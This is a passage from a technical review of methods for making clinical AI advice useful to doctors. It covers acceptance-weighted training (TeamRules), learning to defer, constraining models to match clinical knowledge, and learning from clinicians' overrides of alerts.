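On the hospital data, the team loss reduced accuracy by only 0.004 and raised expected utility by 0.066, but realised utility fell by 0.035. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

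Expected utility can rise simply because a model becomes more confident, even if it has learned nothing new about any patient. Suppose a model predicts that every patient in two groups of 100 will survive. In the first group its confidence is 80% and 90 patients survive. In the second its confidence is 70% and 70 survive. The doctor accepts the advice for the first group and solves the second group's cases without it, which gives an average expected utility of 0.49 and a realised utility of 0.65. If the model's confidence rises to 100% for everyone, the doctor accepts all the advice, including the 30 wrong predictions in the second group. Expected utility then rises to 0.60, while realised utility falls to 0.60.

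Something similar probably happened with the hospital data. Bansal and colleagues report that the retrained model made more high-confidence predictions. Its two utilities are also almost equal, as expected if the predictions that users accepted were nearly certain. About 13% of the patients died, so predicting survival with certainty for every patient would score about 0.74 on both measures. That is higher than the ordinary model's expected utility of 0.694, so the rise to 0.760 after retraining is weak evidence of better advice.

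Bansal and colleagues checked whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch between expected and realised utility. They cut the data to two features and searched linear models exhaustively. On the hospital data, the best model for expected utility gained 0.121 in expected utility but lost 0.009 in realised utility. Searching directly for realised utility raised it by only 0.005. The mismatch therefore comes at least partly from the loss function itself. They still regard expected utility as the right standard for decisions under uncertainty, but it requires probabilities that match real frequencies.

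The credit model lost far more accuracy because its confidence ended up below the threshold everywhere. The user then solved every case and earned a utility of 0.5, so the model's accuracy of 0.482 made no difference. Removing the model's influence was right in terms of expected utility, since the accurate model's 0.487 was slightly worse than having no model. But the accurate model's realised utility was 0.575, so the team was better off with it.

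The benefit also depends on how harmful an error is. When Bansal and colleagues raised the error penalty β from 1 to 5 on the hospital data, the threshold rose to 0.92 and the gain in expected utility disappeared. Medical errors can easily warrant a penalty that large. The method also applies the same β to both kinds of error, whereas most of the people in Ali and colleagues' breast-cancer study thought a missed cancer was many times worse than a false alarm.

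These experiments used simulated users, who followed the acceptance rule and had the same accuracy for all cases. However, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed 228 physicians' answers to difficult sepsis cases and found that performance without AI advice varied widely and was often poor. Doctors can also follow part of a treatment recommendation and change the rest, instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

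### Weighting each case by the chance of acceptance

People often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, therefore replaced the rational user with an estimate of what a particular person does. In their setting, the person makes a decision first, then sees the model's advice and either switches to it or keeps the original decision. If p is the chance that the person accepts contradictory advice in a given case, the team's expected loss for that case is

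p × (loss from the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss from the person's own decision)

Wolczynski and colleagues reasoned that the choice of model does not affect the second part, so training can leave it out and minimise p × (loss from the advice). This weights each training case by its chance of acceptance. If a doctor would accept advice about one patient with probability 0.9 and about another with probability 0.1, a mistake about the first patient counts nine times as much as the same mistake about the second.

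Leaving out the second part is safe only if p stays the same whichever model gives the advice. Suppose a doctor accepts 80% of the advice from model A, which is wrong 10% of the time, and 20% of the advice from model B, which is wrong 20% of the time. The shortened loss is 0.08 for A and 0.04 for B, so training would select B, mainly because the doctor rejects most of its advice. If the doctor's own decisions are wrong 30% of the time, the full loss is 0.14 for A and 0.28 for B, which makes A a much better choice.

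### TeamRules

Wolczynski and colleagues built their weighted loss into an algorithm called TeamRules. It gives advice as short if-then rules, so that an expert can see the reason for each recommendation. Building an advisor for one person takes three steps:

1. The person decides a set of past cases and states how confident they are in each decision. They also see some advice that contradicts them and accept or reject it.
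2. A standard classifier learns to predict acceptance from the details of the case and the person's confidence. Earlier research had found that people who are sure of their own decision are less likely to change it.
3. The algorithm starts with no rules, so the person decides everything. It then repeatedly picks a case that adds to the team's loss, and adds or removes a rule to fix it. It mostly keeps changes that lower the total loss, but early on it also keeps some that don't, to avoid settling too soon on a poor set of rules.

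The finished system advises only when a rule covers the case and the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 0.5.

The loss also adds a penalty, k, for each recommendation that contradicts the person, because experts need time to reconsider a decision. With k at 0.3, ten contradictions add as much to the loss as three wrong decisions. With k at 1, correcting an error lowers the loss by no more than the contradiction raises it, so an advisor minimizes the loss by giving no advice.

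Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules with simulated people on two synthetic data sets and three real ones, none of them medical. The "rational" person accepted advice exactly where their own decisions were weak, and the "irrational" person did the reverse. The "neutral" person accepted advice mostly, but not only, where they were weak. These are the error rates on the FICO credit data, with no charge for contradictions:

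| Simulated person | Person alone | With TeamRules | With rules that use past decisions | With accuracy-only rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Neutral | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.241 |
| Irrational | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.412 |

Rules trained only for accuracy worked best for the rational person, who needed no protection from bad advice. They nearly doubled the irrational person's error rate, while TeamRules gave that person no advice and so did no harm. For the neutral person, probably the most realistic of the three, TeamRules lowered the error rate by 0.001 to 0.018 across the five data sets. TeamRules therefore helped mainly by not making decisions worse.

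These results assume perfect predictions of when the person will accept. Wolczynski and colleagues also trained acceptance models on less and less data, with k set at 0.3. On the credit data, TeamRules generally still outperformed the rules based on past decisions when the acceptance model was 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the simulated person. Collecting even that much data could take a lot of a clinician's time. Hospital logs could supply some of it, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from the overrides recorded in such logs.

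### A later version for heart disease

In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) revised the method and removed its weakest assumption. Acceptance now depends on both the person's confidence and the confidence displayed with the advice. Since different rules may display different confidence, the choice of rules affects p, and the new loss keeps the part for rejected advice.

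This gives a simple test for when to contradict someone. If both kinds of error cost one point and the advice has a probability q of being right, contradicting the person lowers the expected loss only when

p × (2q − 1) > k

With k at 0.1, contradicting a doctor who accepts 60% of contradictions is worthwhile when q is above 0.58, but for a doctor who accepts only 20%, q must be above 0.75. TeamRules can therefore gain from rules that are both accurate and convincing.

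The new experiments again used simulated doctors and included data on heart disease. In one, the doctor was 83% accurate and the best rules trained for accuracy were 78% accurate. Those rules made the team worse than the doctor alone, even with no penalty for contradicting the doctor, while TeamRules either improved the team's performance or avoided making it worse. Another simulated doctor was 90% accurate for men and 60% for women but highly confident about both. Women made up 65% of the cases in which TeamRules contradicted this doctor, although most of the patients were men.

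A third simulation shows how this kind of training can go wrong. A missed diagnosis counted three times as much as a false one, and the simulated doctor missed 40% of the heart disease in younger patients. TeamRules corrected 71% of those misses and reduced the weighted loss by 0.122 per patient, compared with 49% and 0.002 for the accuracy-trained rules. But TeamRules also raised false diagnoses among healthy patients to about five times the doctor's own number, and total errors rose by 18%. That may be acceptable if a missed case is three times as bad as a false diagnosis.

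The confidence displayed to the doctor is harder to defend, because it averaged 87% for advice that contradicted the doctor, and that advice was right only 35% of the time. The displayed figure is a rule's accuracy across all the patients it covers. The rules were less accurate when they disagreed with the doctor, because this doctor was usually right. The accuracy-trained rules had the same problem, with a displayed confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 34%. But training an algorithm to give convincing advice can favor rules with such inflated figures, which could encourage over-reliance.

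TeamRules also assumes that people who receive no advice decide as they would have alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases based on 45 real hospital patients. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased missed diagnoses. Developers should therefore test how clinicians respond when the system gives no advice.

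### When a model changes the user's trust

Even the revised TeamRules treats each case separately, but a model's advice on one patient can affect how a doctor responds to its advice on the next. Earlier methods also left out this effect. *Give Weight to Human Reactions* trains a model with weights based on the user's confidence, because people accept more advice when they are unsure. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) assumes that people accept advice whenever their confidence is below a fixed threshold.

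*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) makes acceptance depend on the model's behaviour. In its formula, people follow their own judgement when they are confident. When they are unsure, they accept advice with a probability of 1 minus the rate at which the model contradicts them in confident cases. If a model disagrees with users in 40% of the cases where they are confident, they accept its advice in 60% of the cases where they are unsure.

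A less accurate model can be more useful if the user accepts its advice more often. Suppose a user is wrong in 40% of the cases they are unsure about, and rejects the model's advice in those cases as often as it contradicts them in cases they are confident about. Model A is wrong in 10% of the unsure cases and contradicts the user in 40% of the confident ones, so the team's error rate in the unsure cases is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. Model B is wrong in 15% of the unsure cases but contradicts the user in only 10% of the confident ones, so the team's error rate in the unsure cases is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 17.5%.

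Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one model generally cannot be the best at both agreeing with confident users and helping unsure ones. They propose training two models and switching between them. In an image-recognition test, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model and up to 6% over a single model trained for the team. The test used real people's accuracy and confidence data but calculated from the formula when they would accept advice. Under the formula, confident users never listen to advice, so agreeing with them does no harm. In a hospital, however, a confident doctor who is wrong might heed a warning that a model trained to agree would not give.

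Acceptance can also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records from a large American health system to study 389 radiologists, some of whose scans went through a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second, although the tool's core function stayed the same. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking less carefully. Either way, training weights based on the first year would have been out of date by the second.

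Acceptance also varied widely among the radiologists, some of whom rejected about half of the flags and others almost none. Radiologists with the same acceptance rate could still use the tool differently. One group moved the cursor over 8% of the tool's alerts and another over 45%, but both agreed with 81% of the flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was checking it. An acceptance model trained only on their decisions would treat the two groups alike, though a more accurate tool might increase acceptance only among the radiologists who were checking.

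### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a second model, called a rejector, assigns each case to either the AI or a clinician. The loss is the AI's error when the AI decides, and the clinician's error plus a penalty for the clinician's time when the clinician decides. Acceptance is not a factor, because nobody reviews the answers that the AI gives alone. Under the team-utility loss and TeamRules, by contrast, a person makes every final decision.

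Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained models to decide when to involve a radiologist, using radiologists' real readings of 324 chest X-rays made with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which assigns each case to either the AI or a radiologist, also reached 92.0%. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's prediction, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

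The third option accounts for acceptance indirectly, because the accuracy of assisted radiologists already reflects what they did with the advice. However, it doesn't tailor the system to individuals, because different radiologists had read different images and Sun and colleagues pooled them into one average reader. The best accuracy came from a rejector whose only input was the finding in question (one of 14, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart), which makes it effectively a list of who should read for each finding. Rejectors that also used the image did no better.

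Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used the same collection of X-rays, with readings by 159 radiologists for two findings. They trained a model to predict the result of having each image read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. Users can set a price for a radiologist's time and get a new policy without retraining. Each policy is scored on how close the reported probabilities were to the correct answers, with that price subtracted.

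With a penalty of 0.02 per reading, the policy averaged 0.765, compared with 0.737 for the best single option applied to every image. It sent 54% of the images to radiologists for one finding and fewer than 2% for the other. Most of the gain came from treating the two findings differently, since using AI-assisted radiologists on every image for the first finding and the AI alone for the second would have scored about 0.76. With a penalty of 0.10, the policy used only the AI. The test set contained only 65 X-rays, so small differences between policies are uncertain.

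Both studies use real radiologists' responses to AI advice to assign cases, but leave the diagnostic model unchanged. Showing people advice may also help less in other tasks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest did almost as well as the best policy. Also showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible amount.

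A rejector also depends on clinicians performing as they did in its training data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts deferral to fatigue, sending a radiologist fewer cases as they tire over the working week. The fatigue pattern comes from a study of radiology residents, but the researchers simulated and exaggerated its effect on X-ray readings to make differences between the methods easier to see.

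## Can a model follow clinical knowledge without losing accuracy?

When a system such as TeamRules shows the reason for a recommendation, a doctor may reject accurate advice because the reason contradicts what they know. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) describes a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to admit could have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

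Some researchers train models to agree with clinical knowledge, hoping that clinicians will accept them more readily. These models often lose little accuracy, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

### Equal accuracy, different reasons

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted whether men would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Doctors expect that survival will not improve as the cancer stage rises if everything else stays the same. A neural network and a model made of decision trees, both trained on the same data, broke this rule in different ways.

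One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently, a problem usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) discusses a model that detected 55.8% of episodes of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Critics had asked whether the patterns it learned matched human physiology, and D'Amour and colleagues found that underspecification left the answer ambiguous. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally good medical models can also give conflicting predictions for individual patients.

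When features are correlated, several models can often be equally accurate. Suppose two blood tests, A and B, always have the same value. A model that scores risk as 2 × A makes the same predictions as one that uses 2 × B or A + B, so all three are equally accurate. If doctors know that A affects the disease and have never heard of B, they will probably find the first model easier to believe.

### The EYE penalty

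Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, use expert knowledge to choose between such models. Their method applies to linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Experts first list the features they know to be risk factors. Training then minimises the prediction error plus λ times a penalty called EYE, for "expert yielded estimates":

penalty = U + √(U² + K²)

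U is the sum of the absolute weights on features not on the list, and K² is the sum of the squared weights on the known risk factors. A weight on an unlisted feature therefore adds to the penalty twice, once directly and once under the square root.

Two older penalties, lasso and ridge, don't use the experts' list. Lasso adds up the absolute values of the weights, which tends to set many of them to zero. Ridge adds up their squares, which keeps most features in the model with small weights. The table shows the value of each penalty in the blood-test example, where the two weights must add up to 2 and only A is a known risk factor.

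| Weight on A | Weight on B | Lasso | Ridge | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 |

Lasso gives all three models the same penalty, so which test stays in can depend on chance. Ridge splits the weight between the tests, while EYE puts all of it on the known risk factor. If A and B were both known risk factors, EYE would split the weight equally, and if neither were, it would penalize all three models equally, as lasso does.

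Wang and colleagues show that a simpler approach, using ridge for the known factors and lasso for the rest, fails when the weights are large, because squares grow faster than absolute values. If the penalty is ½K² + U and the weights total 5, the penalty is smallest when the known factor's weight (K) is 1 and the other feature's weight (U) is 4. EYE avoids this problem because doubling every weight doubles its penalty, so how strongly it favors known factors does not depend on the size of the weights.

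EYE also penalises weights on known factors, so a factor that does not help predict the outcome gets a small weight even if experts listed it. This matters because Wang and colleagues want a model to follow experts only where the data support them.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was predicting which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection. The data covered 143,602 hospital stays and 4,739 features, 264 of which were known risk factors. The second was predicting deaths among 4,000 intensive-care patients using 130 features, including 16 known factors. They measured overlap with clinical knowledge by ranking the features by the size of their weights and calculating how close the known factors came to the top. The overlap score is 1 if the known factors fill the top places. A random ranking would score about 0.06 on the first task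 and 0.12 on the second.

| Model | Infection: AUROC | Infection: overlap | ICU deaths: AUROC | ICU deaths: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Ridge, with larger penalties on unlisted features | 0.768 | 0.031 | 0.810 | 0.209 |
| Known factors only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE with a random list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

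EYE's AUROC was 0.015 below the best model's on the infection task and 0.008 below on the intensive-care task, but its overlap with clinical knowledge was several times that of lasso. A model using only the known factors did much worse, especially on the infection task, so the other features clearly contained useful information.

AUROC fell only slightly with the random list, which suggests that wrong expert advice does limited damage. But the overlap score on the intensive-care data was still 0.589, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strong correlations between the features. A high overlap score is therefore little evidence that the experts' list was right.

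Ross developed a similar penalty for neural networks. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter for a given case, and training penalises the network if small changes in those inputs would alter its prediction. Experts may not know in advance which inputs are misleading, so Ross also trains a series of networks, each penalised for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then choose the network that relies on the most sensible inputs. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) instead penalises a model when its predictions differ from those of a simple model with only a few features.

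### Expert-Augmented Machine Learning

An expert's list of risk factors doesn't show how much each factor matters or how the factors combine. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected more detailed knowledge by asking clinicians about groups of patients.

The study used 24,508 intensive-care cases from the MIMIC-II database and 17 features, such as age and heart rate. An algorithm turned these into 126 rules that helped predict death in hospital. Each rule describes a group, such as patients over 75 with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness. Fifteen clinicians then rated each group's risk of death on a five-point scale, compared with that of all patients, without seeing the actual death rates. This took them 41 minutes on average, far less than reviewing thousands of cases would have.

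Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate. The gap between a rule's two ranks measures how far the clinicians disagree with the data. In one version of the method, the penalty for each rule is

λ × (gap in rank ÷ spread of the clinicians' ratings) × absolute weight of the rule

The spread is the standard deviation of the 15 ratings. If a rule has a gap of 40 places and a spread of 0.5, the method multiplies its weight by 80. With a spread of 1, it multiplies the weight by 40, because the ratings are a weaker reason to distrust the data when clinicians disagree with each other. The developer sets λ according to how much they trust the clinicians overall. If λ is zero, the clinicians' ratings have no effect on the model.

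The experiments barely tested this allowance for disagreement among clinicians. The main experiments removed the rules with the largest gaps, and a more gradual version limited the effect of the spread to 20% of the penalty.

The gaps also revealed errors in the data. Clinicians expected patients with very low consciousness scores to be at high risk, but many of these patients had a low death rate. The database listed patients on breathing tubes with the lowest score because staff could not assess them. In a later version of the data, 19% of patients with tubes died, compared with 28% of patients who had low scores but no tube. A measure of blood oxygen had a similar problem. It was missing for 54% of patients, most of whom had no tube, so the algorithm partly learned to use it as a sign of who was on a tube.

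In other cases, the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise fairly well, and underestimated the danger of high levels of urea or bilirubin in the blood. A penalty based on disagreement with the clinicians treats these cases the same way as the database errors, so it also makes the model less likely to learn something the clinicians didn't know.

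### When does clinical knowledge improve accuracy?

Gennatas and colleagues tested their models on three datasets. On held-out patients from the original database, removing rules that the clinicians disagreed with made predictions worse. The other two datasets were the same patients after the database's owners had recoded some of the features, and new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. On both, removing the rules with the most disagreement improved predictions, but keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made them worse again, probably because the model was then too simple.

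Clinical knowledge also reduced the amount of data needed. Models restricted to rules with fairly close agreement reached their best performance on the recoded data with about 400 training patients, while models that used all the rules needed about 800. This advantage disappeared when Gennatas and colleagues both trained and tested the models on the recoded data.

One explanation that fits these results is that a rule based on a coding habit works until the habit changes, so removing the rule before then lowers accuracy. A rule based on physiology is more likely to keep working after the change. However, the evidence comes from a single hospital, and a change of hospital might affect accuracy differently from a change in coding.

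Developers usually tune a model on held-out patients from the same records as the training patients. Gennatas and colleagues warn that, with enough data, this tuning will set λ to zero and discard the clinicians' knowledge. Developers need data on patients from another period or hospital to find out whether the knowledge helps.

Constraining a model to follow clinical knowledge doesn't necessarily reduce its accuracy, even on data similar to its training data. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which features should only raise or only lower a patient's chance of survival, then constrained a model to follow the answers and trained it on records from a cohort of 85,432 men. It performed as well as the unconstrained model. Evidently, many different models could perform equally well on this data, and the constraint led training to one that agreed with the clinicians.

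### Editing a finished model

Clinicians can also correct a model after training, provided they can see how it works. Additive models are well suited to this, because they calculate risk as a sum of separate curves:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + …

Each curve shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and a clinician can edit one curve without affecting the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making these edits. (This is a different Wang from the one who developed EYE.) Users can flatten a curve, smooth it or make it rise steadily, and immediately see how the change affects accuracy.

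Two physicians on the research team helped edit models for sepsis and pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply after the age of 100, perhaps because the data included so few people that old. The team raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and produced two more false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. In the sepsis model, many very low blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician chose to give them a high risk because a missed case seemed worse than a false alarm.

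The team also removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. A test on old records can't show whether that was right. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died after prompt intensive care and 15% would have died without it. An estimate of 5% will score better on any test drawn from the same records, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 15% figure. Removing the effect of asthma gives these patients only an average risk, and Wang, Kale and colleagues note that their true risk may be higher.

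*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a whole model being inspected in this way. The model predicted which patients at a German hospital would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting its 85 curves and surfaces, found problems with 33 and removed 18. They removed ten because nobody could interpret them, six because they contradicted medical knowledge and six because they reflected quirks in the data, such as an outdated way of measuring blood clotting, with some removed for more than one reason.

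The table compares versions of the model. The precision–recall area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, and guessing would score about 0.06.

| Model | Precision–recall area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single-feature curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same, plus 5 two-feature surfaces | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Standard black-box model with 1,423 features | 0.123 | 0.665 |

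The inspection probably had little effect on accuracy, although Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that it improved the model. The team removed all five two-feature surfaces, and the version that never had them performed at least as well as the inspected one. The team also removed 13 curves, which left AUROC almost unchanged and may have slightly reduced the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

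The inspection also showed that such judgements are uncertain. The physicians found it hard to consider one feature at a time and tended to invent explanations for odd curves. They were more inclined to trust the algorithm when they understood a curve less well. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have removed different curves. Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model also disagreed about which patterns to change, and one worried that people could add any relationship they wanted.

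### Letting health workers change the training data

Clinicians can influence a model by choosing the data it learns from, without looking at its curves. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), 74 doctors, nurses and other health workers tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Half worked manually, choosing which features to include and setting upper and lower limits for their values. The other half could only review and apply automatic corrections for problems such as outliers. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

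In the manual group, 84% of participants made the model more accurate than the original, compared with 67% in the automatic group. About 71% of the manual group's attempts improved accuracy, compared with 51% of the automatic group's. Participants were trying to maximise accuracy and could keep adjusting the data until the figure rose, so some of the gain may not carry over to new patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control can lead to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data.

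Scores on a trust questionnaire did not change significantly in either group, and participants who achieved higher accuracy did not reliably trust the system more. Some participants in the manual group worried that changing medical data was risky. The study recorded what participants said about the system but did not test whether they would follow its predictions.

### Does agreement lead to acceptance?

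Most of these methods are based on the assumption that clinicians will accept a model more readily if it agrees with what they know. The studies of EYE, Expert-Augmented Machine Learning and model editing measured accuracy and agreement, but they did not test this assumption by comparing how often clinicians followed the original and corrected models.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2001 paper by Pazzani, Mani and colleagues, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*. They trained rules to screen for dementia and to assess the risk of intellectual disability. Some of the rules had to respect the direction in which each feature was known to affect risk. These rules were at least as accurate as the others, and on average experts said they were more willing to use them in practice. This supports the assumption that clinicians are more likely to accept a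 model that follows clinical knowledge, but the study measured only what experts said they would do, and they could read the rules in full. A doctor who sees only a risk score may never notice that the model behind it contradicts medical knowledge.

Vallon and colleagues studied this difficulty in a randomised experiment. Because two risk scores are harder to compare than two written answers from a language model, the researchers showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models had reached their predictions for individual patients. Clinicians saw the difference more clearly when the models handled a patient more differently. Developers could in principle use clinicians' choices between the models as preference pairs for training, but they would learn little from patients for whom the models work in similar ways.

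It may also matter whose knowledge the model follows. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) uses language models instead of clinicians as a source of expert knowledge. This could help with rare diseases, which have few specialists, but agreement with a language model is even weaker evidence that doctors will accept the result.

Clinicians could also accept a model because it shares their mistakes. In Gennatas and colleagues' study, clinicians overestimated the danger of old age in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They might have preferred a model that did the same, but it would have confirmed their error in the cases where accurate advice could have corrected it.

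## What can be learned from rejected and overridden advice?

Hospitals already have extensive records of rejected advice, mostly from prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies, interacting drugs and unusual doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found override rates from 46% to 96%. An override is a possible training label because a qualified person has seen the advice and turned it down. But clinicians override advice for many reasons, and only some of them mean that the advice was bad.

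### Why clinicians override alerts

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and physicians checked samples of overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. They judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians most often said they overrode an alert because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who overrides an interaction alert and orders extra blood tests may agree entirely with the warning.

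Clinicians are right to override some alerts, but a developer can't assume they always are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors frequently overrode, and found only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode most often. Reviewers considered 68% of these overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin).

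Doctors also override many alerts because they want more information before they decide. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would remeasure the blood pressure, review the chart or talk to the patient. Training a model to treat every override as a judgment that the patient did not need treatment would therefore mislabel most of them.

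Clinicians often give no reason for overriding advice. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and for 37.7% they gave no reason. When clinicians do type comments, software can help to sort them. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise such comments. A stated reason may still leave out the clinician's general view of AI. In 10 of 11 studies covered by the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations.

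### Accepting part of a recommendation

Treatment advice raises a further difficulty, because a clinician can follow some of it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis on a screen. The patients were real, but their treatment was long over. For three of the four, the clinicians also saw advice from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers found four patterns of behaviour:

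| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice | Decisions it did not influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely or not at all | 6 of 9 |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient did not improve within a couple of hours. Software that compared this decision with the recommendation would record a rejection, although the two plans differed mainly in timing.

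A system that learns from accepted advice can also overestimate its influence on clinicians. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice chose the same combination of treatments as the AI about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for clinicians who did not see it. Most of the apparent acceptance was therefore agreement that would have occurred anyway.

The clinicians' objections contained information that a yes-or-no record would lose. Several rejected the amounts of fluid the model recommended, and one compared a dose of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The model's dose levels were low because its designers had divided past doses into equal-sized groups, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods. Developers could fix that without changing which patients the model recommends fluids for. Eleven clinicians also said they would examine the patient for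 information the AI lacked, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded.

Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the AI departed from common practice, so the 42% is not an estimate for everyday use. The study shows how clinicians accept some parts of a recommendation and change others, but not whether their changes improved it, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients.

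### Sorting overrides by cause

*Learning from Disagreement*, a framework that Prabhjot Singh and colleagues published in April 2026, proposes a way to turn such responses into training data. The team works for Altitude, a company that has deployed a system of this kind in clinics paid according to patients' outcomes. They say validation is under way but report no results yet, so the framework is a detailed but untested proposal.

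The main example is a patient with heart failure. The system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about a quarter, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Singh and colleagues distinguish five possible causes of an override, each of which calls for a different correction:

| Type | Cause | What should change | Example |
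|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something the system does not | The patient information the model uses | The patient has stopped taking a medicine |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The value the model gives the action | An experienced doctor considers the patient's potassium too high |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit |
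| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The model's information about local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | The estimate of the clinician's capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug |

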